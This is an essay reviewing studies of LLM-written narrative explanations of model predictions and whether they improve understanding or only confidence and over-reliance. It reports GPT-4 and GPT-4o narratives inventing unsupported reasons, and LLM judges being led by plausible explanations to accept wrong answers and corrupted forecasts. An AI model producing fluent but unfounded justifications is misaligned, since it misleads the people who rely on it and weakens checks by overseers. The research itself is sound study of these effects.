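A narrative that matches its scores is useful only to readers who can understand it. Studies of readers measure preference (which explanation people like or find convincing), felt understanding (how well they think they understand) or tested understanding (how many questions they answer correctly). Researchers often report one of these as another. For example, participants in a survey described in *ContextualSHAP* (2025) rated how well they felt they understood a bare prediction, a LIME or SHAP chart, and a chart with a summary by ChatGPT. The paper reports the result as both a strong preference for the chart with text and a significant improvement in comprehension.

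What a test of understanding measures also depends on where its correct answers come from. If the examiner asks which feature mattered most in the decision on the young loan applicant and marks the answers against her SHAP scores, the test measures whether readers understand the score table. To test whether readers understand the model, the examiner could ask if a loan of 3,000 euros would have changed the decision, and would have to run the model to get the correct answer.

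### How convincing the stories were

Martens and colleagues ran four surveys on the stories GPT-4 wrote for XAIstories. Their best-known result comes from 66 members of the public recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read two stories about predictions, together with the feature values but without the SHAP scores. One story, which explains why a model predicted that a student would fail mathematics, begins with the claim that the student "has been going through a challenging time". The listed features include poor health, but none of them records a challenging time.

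The survey asked whether each story gave a convincing interpretation of the prediction, and 93.2% of the answers were yes, which is consistent with 123 of 132. Participants who answered no had to explain why, which may have discouraged some of them. Participants had no second explanation to compare with the story, so the figure measures how plausible they found the stories, not whether they preferred them to scores. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) nevertheless reports it as the share of cases in which users found narratives more convincing than the SHAP explanations alone.

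In another survey, 36 data scientists from the researchers' network saw the stories along with the SHAP scores and a chart of them. They found the stories convincing in 77.8% of their evaluations. Seeing the scores may have made them more critical, as may their training. Five objected to the assumptions in the stories, which one described as "postulating beyond the facts". Only 38.9% felt that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected the stories to have that effect on a general audience.

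The image survey comes closest to controlling for plausibility. Each of 82 participants wrote a short explanation of why a classifier had mislabelled an image, then compared it with GPT-4's explanation. For some explanations, the researchers told GPT-4 which part of the image had changed the classifier's answer when blurred. In one image, which showed a lighthouse that the classifier had labelled a missile, this part was a cloud, and GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might look like the trail of a missile launch. Without this information, GPT-4 attributed the error to the lighthouse's long shape.

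Participants rated GPT-4's story as at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases when GPT-4 had the information, and in 66.8% when it did not. (The abstract of Martens and colleagues' journal version gives the first figure as over 78%.) Taking away the only evidence about what the classifier had used made fairly little difference to how convincing the stories were. Both figures are significantly above 50%, but if the possible answers were better, equal and worse, a participant who chose at random would rate the story as equal or better about 67% of the time. Participants spent only five seconds on average reading and judging a story, enough to read its 25 or so words once.

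### What the comprehension test measured

The fourth survey tested understanding. Martens and colleagues asked 68 people to imagine working at a bank and gave them four tasks, each once with a story and once with a SHAP plot. The table shows the share of correct answers, except in the last row, which shows how often participants made the same decision as the model:

| Task | With a story | With a SHAP plot |
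|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how changing two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that corresponds to the story or plot | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide whether to give credit | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The improvement in choosing a summary is very large, but part of it may come from the form of the stories. GPT-4 had instructions to end each story with a summary, so readers could look for the option closest to that ending. Readers of a plot had to work out the summary.

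Martens and colleagues call the correct answers to the first three tasks objective because they are based on the model's behaviour, but they do not explain how they obtained those answers. If the correct summary came from the SHAP scores, the first task measured how well people had understood those scores. The second task could test understanding of the model itself if the researchers changed the two features and reran it. If they instead took the answer from the signs of the scores, they rewarded an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved can be no better than guessing. The third task, as worded, is about the story or plot, and the stories had no clear advantage on it.

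Each question was also about a different applicant. Unless the researchers swapped the applicants between participants, some of the differences could be due to easier cases. The survey compared prose with a chart, so it does not show that a story is easier to understand than a description. A plain list of sentences with a one-line summary might have done just as well.

In the survey, 72.1% of participants said the stories were faster to understand than the plots, but on average participants took 10.6% longer to answer with a story. Martens and colleagues argue that the extra time was worthwhile, because people who took longer over the stories answered more accurately, while extra time on the plots brought no significant improvement. However, the estimated effects of an extra second are almost identical, at 0.00059 for stories and 0.00061 for plots. Only the estimate for stories was precise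 enough to be statistically significant, so the data do not show that extra time helps more with stories.

### Adding text to graphs and charts

Two further studies compared people's ratings of a technical display with and without text. In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) generated narratives for graph neural networks, which make predictions from items and the links between them. One of their models predicted whether a basketball player earned more than the median salary, using facts about the player and his Twitter connections to other players. An existing tool, GNNExplainer, shows the most important connections as a diagram and gives each feature an importance score. GPT-4o turned this output into a narrative.

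Twenty machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated the diagram with scores, the narrative, and both together. They rated their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Diagram and scores | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Increases trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Gives insight into the factors | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Satisfying | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
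| Gives confidence in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Suitable for telling others | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Likely to use | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Participants rated the narrative alone significantly higher than the diagram on four of the eight qualities: understandable, satisfying, convincing and suitable for telling others. The smallest gain was in insight. They rated the combination significantly higher than the diagram on all eight, and 19 of the 20 considered narratives a useful addition. The study didn't test participants with questions about the model, so it measured only their preferences and their sense of understanding.

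The published examples show why a test would have been useful. GNNExplainer's scores rank features by importance but do not show whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, so GPT-4o had to supply the direction. It wrote that playing more games "often signals competence and reliability", which sounds like a reason for a high salary but is an assumption. For the film *8½*, the model predicted a rating of 7.96 out of 10, and low box-office revenue was among the important features. GPT-4o suggested that low revenue might go with "possibly high artistic value". A fluent writer can find a plausible explanation for almost any feature, whichever way it influenced the prediction.

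*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested seven kinds of explanation graphics with 128 participants. The graphics included SHAP and LIME charts, highlighted text, and a heatmap of a circuit board. GPT-5.6 Sol received each graphic along with information about the model and the task, and wrote an explanation of how to read the graphic and what it meant. Participants viewed each graphic twice, once with the explanation and once without, in random order. Each time, they rated their trust in the prediction and their agreement with "I understand how the model works" on five-point scales.

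Adding text raised felt understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01, gains of 0.35 and 0.26 points after rounding. Felt understanding rose for all seven graphics. People who rarely used explanation tools gained more, perhaps because they found the graphics harder to read. Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their results were similar. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts by the older GPT-4o produced gains of 0.43 in felt understanding and 0.30 in trust, so there is no sign that a stronger model's texts made people feel they understood more.

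Felt understanding rose most, by 0.53 points, for the heatmap of the circuit board. The accompanying text explains that yellow marks the areas that most influenced the model's assessment and points out a suspicious area near a connector. It also warns that the heatmap does not show why the anomaly occurred or what type of defect it is. The text helps readers interpret the heatmap but says very little about how the model works, which is what participants had rated their understanding of.

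The same text mentions that heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. The prompt included a request for such results where available. Readers may therefore have trusted the prediction more because they had read about this success, without understanding the model any better. In the statistical analysis, nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in felt understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have helped people understand, or may have sounded logical enough to create an illusion of understanding. They recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

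### Reasons with nothing in them

People sometimes respond to the form of a reason without considering its content. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. The person gave no reason, a real reason such as being in a rush, or the empty reason "because I have to make copies", which added no information because everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. When the person had only a few pages to copy, the empty reason worked about as well as the real one, and both worked better than no reason. When the person had many pages, the empty reason no longer helped.

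Researchers call this type of explanation placebic, meaning that it looks like an explanation but carries no relevant information. Langer's result suggests that placebic explanations work best when little is at stake. A rejected loan applicant might read an explanation more carefully than someone rating examples in an online survey.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested placebic explanations with people learning two chess tactics. When players made a mistake during practice, a program showed them the best move, either alone or with an explanation the researchers had written. One placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", which the players already knew. A useful one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." After practice, the players solved puzzles without help.

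*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) repeated the design with 189 people who had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security benefits. The placebic texts stated, for example, that filing at 70 would bring a person the most benefits in the long run. The useful ones gave the reason, which was that people who expect a long life should wait in order to receive higher monthly payments. These are the results of the two tests:

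| Explanation during practice | Chess score (higher is better) | Error in claiming age (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 0.102 | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 0.129 | 2.52 years |

In both studies, people given useful explanations did significantly better than people given placebic ones. Their advantage over people given no explanation was not significant in chess, and in the Social Security study it was significant for the bonus payments people earned but not for their average error. The chess results come from only 70 people, after the researchers excluded 163 of 371 attempts at test puzzles as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes.

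The ratings did not show these differences. In the chess study, the three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how helpful they found the explanations. This does not prove that their ratings were equal, because a difference is easy to miss in small groups. The Social Security study tested for equality and found that placebic and useful explanations produced equal satisfaction with the AI assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. It could establish neither a difference nor equality in satisfaction with the practice session or in the perceived power of the explanations.

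People who did well on the Social Security test rated the practice session and the explanations' power higher, so some ratings probably reflect how successful people felt. Although the empty reason worked at the photocopier, placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation in either study, contrary to what Shymanski and colleagues had expected.

The researchers wrote these explanations, each one to a few sentences long, to teach a task, not as narratives about a black-box model. The explanations contained nothing false, so the studies show that satisfied readers may have learned nothing, but they don't show that readers accept false statements. None of the surveys of XAIstories, GraphXAIN or the seven graphics included a placebic text for comparison. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of energy forecasts described in the next section, did include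 one.

### When people test their own understanding

Attribution scores can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed people a table of 16 loan requests with a random forest's predictions of default risk, and shaded each cell according to its SHAP value. They observed 40 people directly and ran a second study online with 107. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell when the researchers examined how well they understood the model.

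Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. People who can name the parts of a bicycle often believe they can explain how it works, until someone asks them to. Chromik and colleagues suggest that SHAP values cause the same confusion because they show which features a model uses but not how those features interact. Narratives may cause it too. A reader who can retell the story about the loan applicant could easily mistake that for knowing how the forest reached its prediction.

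In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), people used charts of LIME or SHAP attribution scores to answer questions about two cases. Of the 20 who gave feedback, 15 said the second case was easier, and one of them explained that it was now clear how to use the charts. But none of the 15 answered the questions about that case correctly.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared perceived and tested understanding more closely. With Shapley values, participants' average score on questions about understanding rose from 1.06 to 1.52. Participants also believed the explanations would help them work out what someone could change to get a different result, but their average score on questions about this rose only from 0.49 to 0.55, which was not significant. Counterfactual explanations improved understanding little but raised the score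 on the questions about changes to 1.05. These preliminary results fit the mathematics, because a SHAP value does not show what would happen if a feature changed.

More information can raise people's confidence while making their performance worse. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, asked 8,860 adults to accept or challenge decisions by a simple credit algorithm. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data or a flawed rule. People who received more information about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident about challenging decisions, but on average they judged the decisions less well. The most effective explanation overall listed the data available to the algorithm. It helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but made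 them worse at spotting incorrect data.

Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information gives people more to search through, or leads them to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sensible. If the second idea is right, a good narrative could have the same effect, because it makes the path from the features to the decision easy to follow. The experiment did not test narratives, though.

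### The case for an explanation people can read

Defenders of narratives can reply that an explanation nobody can read is useless, however faithful it is. Cedro and Martens argue that technical outputs defeat the purpose of explaining when people outside data science struggle to understand them. Martens and colleagues add that EU data-protection law requires clear and plain language. They also repeat a complaint by Miller and others that AI researchers design explanations for themselves, which Miller calls "inmates running the asylum".

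*The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts want from explanations under EU data-protection law. Participants described a SHAP plot as "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and one wrote that text was usually easier to understand than plots. Two considered the explanations potentially misleading.

The strongest evidence for the defenders of narratives comes from the XAIstories test. If the answer key was sound, only 33.8% of the people who saw a SHAP plot chose the correct summary of the reasons. Readers can draw the wrong conclusions from accurate scores, and a correct narrative would leave those readers better informed.

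This argument supports readable text, whether description or narrative, and gives no reason to remove the scores. In the GraphXAIN study, people rated the narrative with the diagram at least as highly as the narrative alone on every quality, and significantly higher on suitability for communicating to others. One data scientist in the XAIstories survey said it was easier to check a story against the numbers than to construct one from them. Most loan applicants would still need someone else to check the story for them.

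Even a partly understood explanation can be useful if it helps people ask the right question. One participant in *The explanation dialogues* thought that customers could contest a decision without understanding the SHAP explanation, because they would know "where to further inquire". From her scores, the young loan applicant would know to ask about the credit amount. The XAIstories text about her would be easier to read, but it reverses the direction of most of the effects, so she would ask about the wrong features.

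## Whether narratives improve decisions or only confidence

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested whether narratives help people decide whether to follow a model's prediction. Of 320 people recruited online, half judged whether a person in US census data earned more than $108,000 a year, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a course. For each decision, they saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and then saw whether the answer was correct. Each participant made 20 decisions after six practice rounds.

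A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, worded neutrally or in one of two more persuasive styles. GPT-4o had made the predictions itself, without SHAP values, so these texts were narrative self-explanations. One neutral text explains why a 28-year-old manager who works only 28 hours a week probably has a high income. It suggests that bonuses and stock options "can significantly boost income", although the table records neither. The text uses this assumption to explain away the short working week, which was the most obvious evidence against the prediction.

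Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. About three in ten participants were more accurate than GPT-4o, whether they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral narrative. But people followed GPT-4o's predictions significantly more often when they saw a neutral narrative. Making the texts more persuasive did not improve decisions either.

The researchers found no evidence that narratives changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, but they did not test whether narratives raised average confidence.

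GPT-4o's predictions were right roughly 70% of the time, so following them more often might have been expected to raise accuracy. A further analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, suggests why it didn't. Much of the extra agreement came in cases where GPT-4o was wrong. These invented figures for an AI that is right 70% of the time show how the effects can cancel out:

| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct decisions |
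|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 90% | 70% | 72% |
| With a narrative | 95% | 82% | 72% |

Following wrong advice is called over-reliance. In this example, the narrative increases over-reliance by 12 percentage points, and a researcher who measured only accuracy would not notice it.

The experiment compared narratives with bare predictions, so it cannot show whether a SHAP table would have done better or worse. The XAIstories survey compared stories with SHAP plots, but only one of its questions was about a decision. On that question, people agreed with the model equally often with either explanation.

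### When more acceptance helps

Accepting advice more often improves decisions only when the advice is right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a case in which explanations did help. They asked 240 people to assess the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no significant change in how often people rejected wrong advice.

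The AI was right in 75% of cases. If the explanations had no effect in the other 25%, they would have raised overall accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, and Mishra and colleagues did find that accuracy improved. However, they interpret the improvement as people following the AI more often, not as people getting better at recognising its mistakes. The same tendency would lower accuracy if the AI were usually wrong.

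*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports another fairly favourable result, from a fact-checking experiment in which an AI judged whether claims were true. The AI's written explanations picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how those parts supported the verdict or affected its certainty. People who read these explanations did not over-rely on wrong advice more than people who were given no explanations. Sun describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that participants used the explanations in 48.1% of cases when the AI was wrong and 55.5% when it was right. One participant wrote that reading them sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic".

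*Show me the evidence* contrasts this with earlier studies in which explanations that summarised the case for a verdict misled people. The researchers suggest that inconsistencies are easier to notice when a text points to specific evidence, but warn that an AI could cite evidence selectively. Most narratives about SHAP scores resemble the summaries more than the evidence-based texts, because a reader of the loan applicant's narrative has no document to check whether the applicant's age really moved the model's output in her favour.

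### Clinicians reading chest X-rays

Professional training does not necessarily protect people from over-reliance. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. An AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw only the suggestion for 20 images. For the other 60, they also saw a heatmap (a form of feature attribution), a written explanation, or both, with 20 images for each format. A model trained on sentences from real radiology reports generated the written explanations.

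Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance, even though the researchers doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth of participants. Showing a heatmap with the text reduced over-reliance, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation.

Three radiologists had also rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. These ratings did not measure faithfulness. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and highly rated explanations misled participants into agreeing. In another, it wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and poorly rated explanations helped participants notice the error. When the AI was right, highly rated explanations helped participants, while poorly rated ones led some to reject a correct suggestion.

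Better-written explanations with fewer factual errors therefore do not always lead to better decisions. If a system produced excellent explanations for all its suggestions, clinicians would lose one of the signs that might help them recognise the wrong ones.

### Conversation compared with a dashboard

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared several ways of presenting the same kinds of explanation. In the study, 306 people decided on ten loan applications. They made an initial decision, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their minds. One group received no explanation. A second had a dashboard with a SHAP chart and four other tools, including one for changing an applicant's details and rerunning the model. Two groups used the same tools through a scripted chat, and for one of these groups the chat also discussed the features that participants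 had named as reasons for their own decision. The last group could type questions to GPT-4, which ran the tools and explained the results in its own words.

The table gives average results. The middle column covers cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the last column covers the reverse.

| Explanation | Correct final decisions | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer |
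|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat about their reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and every group was less accurate than the AI, which was right on seven of the ten applications. All four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct decision when the AI disagreed. The effect was strongest among GPT-4 users, who did this significantly more often than dashboard users. GPT-4 users also spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for dashboard users and 22 for people given no explanation.

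He and colleagues suspect that the explanations created an illusion of understanding and that fluent conversation strengthened it. GPT-4 users were also worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the features that SHAP ranked highest, so they had learned less about the score table. But they did not report more trust in the AI than those groups, and it is not clear why they deferred to it more often.

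The size of the effect also calls for caution. The AI was wrong on only three applications, so each participant's figure in the last column comes from at most three decisions. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after planning the rest of the study, and a conversation differs from a single narrative in many ways besides its prose.

### Scores can cause over-reliance too

The dashboard, which included no narrative from a language model, halved the share of people who kept a correct decision. Earlier research had found similar problems with technical explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* recounts a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of people and AI. In another study that year, by Sérgio Jesus and colleagues, people decided less accurately with LIME or SHAP explanations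 than with the raw data alone.

The evidence is mixed. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations based on feature importance helped people adopt correct advice without making them less likely to override wrong advice. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

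Explaining predictions in either form therefore risks over-reliance. Results from the GPT-4 chat and the written X-ray explanations suggest that fluent text can increase over-reliance, but no large experiment has compared how often people follow wrong advice when given a narrative with how often they do when given the exact table of scores behind it.

### Five experiments on energy forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness*, by Lukassen's team, tested narratives written from SHAP scores more directly, but used language models as judges instead of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the narratives, made 2,730 judgments about weekly forecasts of one French household's electricity use. The team prompted both models to judge as someone with a limited background in machine learning.

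The researchers chose narratives of a kind that had scored well on accuracy and clarity in their earlier study. They kept the SHAP scores on display in the comparisons, so that any benefit would have to come from the narrative. The experiments used these tasks:

1. The judge estimated how far off a forecast was, choosing among under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30% and 30% or more.
2. The judge did the same task with no narrative, the right narrative or one written for a different week.
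3. The researchers changed the three most influential features, and the judge predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5%.
4. The judge studied five past forecasts and their outcomes, with or without narratives, and then estimated the error of a new forecast that had no narrative.
5. The judge decided whether a forecast was reliable, after the researchers had corrupted the input data in some cases.

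These are the shares of correct answers:

| Experiment | Without a narrative | With a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Size of the error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. Size of the error, repeated | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 3. Effect of changed features | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Learning from past forecasts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5. Normal data, judged reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 5. Corrupted data, judged unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

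Only the last difference is statistically significant. The small decline in the first row probably comes from unusable replies. The judges failed to give a readable confidence rating in 38 of 240 cases with a narrative and 13 of 120 without, and the study counted these as wrong. Excluding these cases, accuracy was 46.5% with a narrative and 46.7% without.

The other results do not demonstrate a benefit from narratives, but they do not prove that narratives are useless. With 60 forecasts, the estimates are very imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a 21% reduction in the odds of a correct answer to a 137% increase in the third experiment, and from a 25% reduction to more than a fourfold increase in the fourth. The researchers also defined a range of effects too small to matter, and none of their estimates fell firmly inside it.

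### Confidence without accuracy

The first experiment also included judges who saw only the features and the forecast. Average confidence was 3.33 out of 5 for these judges, 3.81 with SHAP scores and the model's typical error added, and 3.92 with a narrative as well. Most of the increase came from adding the scores and typical error. The further rise with a narrative was not significant, and neither addition significantly improved accuracy.

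The second experiment tested whether confidence depended on a narrative's content. Average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one from another week. The researchers conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. This would resemble the photocopier experiment, in which an empty reason sometimes worked as well as a real one.

The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but weak. The rise in confidence with the right narrative was significant, while the rise with the wrong one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The two rises did not differ significantly, but that does not show they were equal. Both were small, at 0.14 and 0.09 points. The right narratives raised only DeepSeek-R1's average confidence, while GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00.

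It is still surprising that the wrong narratives did not lower confidence, because the judges had the correct SHAP scores in the same prompt and could have detected that the text described a different forecast. But the mismatched narratives described the same household and forecasting model, so much of their information about typical errors and seasonal patterns would still have been relevant.

Completely irrelevant text can have the opposite effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Explanations taken from a different question made all 14 more inclined to reject answers. Generic explanations with no details about the question had the same effect on average, but it was slight.

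Most of the models were more likely to accept an answer when given an explanation that supported that particular answer. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with an ordinary explanation written after the answer, and 28.6% with the answer's original step-by-step reasoning. With explanations, they also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. In Cai and colleagues' analysis, the explanations changed how likely the models were to accept an answer but did not clearly change their ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

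### Why an accurate narrative can reassure wrongly

The experiment with corrupted data shows a similar change. In cold months, the researchers set the previous week's electricity consumption about 20% below the lowest figure in the data, and in warm months about 20% above the highest. They altered the six weeks before in the same direction. They then reran the forecasting model, recalculated the SHAP scores and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new narratives.

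DeepSeek-R1 correctly classified 55% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative and 29% with one. GPT-4o's rate fell from 5% to 0.8%. Nearly all of the overall fall from 30% to 15% therefore came from one judge, DeepSeek-R1.

The narratives seem to have made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable. They roughly tripled the odds of that answer for both normal and corrupted data, although the change for normal data was not quite significant. The answer was correct only for normal data. The experiment had no mismatched narratives, so it cannot show whether the judges were responding to what the text said or just to its presence.

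According to the researchers, the texts faithfully described the SHAP scores for the corrupted data. SHAP divides up whatever prediction the model makes, sensible or not. If someone enters an impossible figure for last week's consumption, the scores still add up correctly and show how far that figure moved the forecast. A narrative can then describe those scores accurately and give a coherent reason for a forecast that is too wrong to use.

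Including the model's typical error in the prompt does not solve this. For one ordinary week, GPT-4o wrote, "You can reasonably trust the prediction", and suggested a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours either way. Actual consumption was about 33 kilowatt-hours above the forecast. The margin came from the model's errors over all the test weeks, so it could not show whether that week was unusual.

Lukassen's team thought language models might use their general knowledge to point out strange inputs. Instead, the models presented the effects of those inputs as sensible. Their instructions were to explain the forecast, not to check the data, and a different prompt might have produced more warnings.

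These results come from one household, one forecasting model and one kind of data corruption. The researchers suspect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent text, but have not tested this. The experiments with people support only part of the pattern. GPT-4o's narratives increased agreement with the AI but not accuracy in the census and student decisions, while the used-car explanations improved accuracy.

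### Possible remedies

**Showing the scores beside the text** has the most support from studies of people, because heatmaps reduced the over-reliance that written explanations caused among clinicians. But DeepSeek-R1 had the SHAP scores beside every narrative and still missed more corrupted forecasts. The results may differ because a clinician can check whether the marked area of an X-ray shows the suggested disease, while a SHAP value offers nothing comparable to check. The evidence-based explanations in the fact-checking experiment also gave readers something to check.

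Extra detail can also make advice more persuasive without making it more informative. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, seeing them led people to follow the combined advice more often, although that advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing them did not change people's decisions. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict and stating what the conflict means for the AI's reliability, but they did not test this design.

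**Asking people to decide first** is a "cognitive forcing" method, meant to make them think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such methods reduced over-reliance but required more effort. Their study predates the current narrative systems. Everyone in He and colleagues' experiment decided first, and people with explanations still gave up many correct decisions. No group saw the AI's answer immediately, so deciding first may have helped somewhat, but it did not prevent the problem. The version of the chat that returned to participants' own reasons did not significantly improve reliance either.

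Cai and colleagues tried a similar method with language models, asking them to answer the question themselves before judging someone else's answer. They also tried prompts urging caution. Both methods gave limited protection, and results varied between models.

Separate warnings have had some success with people. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues, in which people answered logic questions with a language model's help. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve their reliance on the model. Other warnings reduced over-reliance but made people slower. The paper also cites research in which showing a measure of the AI's uncertainty led to better decisions than showing a prediction alone. Neither result involved narratives about attribution scores. In the fact-checking experiment, Sun found no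 difference in over-reliance between prose explanations of the AI's uncertainty, explanations of the verdict, and no explanation.

*Quality Without Usefulness* recommends showing a warning about unusual data separately, before the narrative, so that fluent text cannot obscure it. The researchers have not tested this. A program without a language model would have flagged every one of their corrupted forecasts by comparing the previous week's consumption with the range in the training data, because the researchers had set that figure outside the range. It would not have flagged a bad forecast made from ordinary-looking data.
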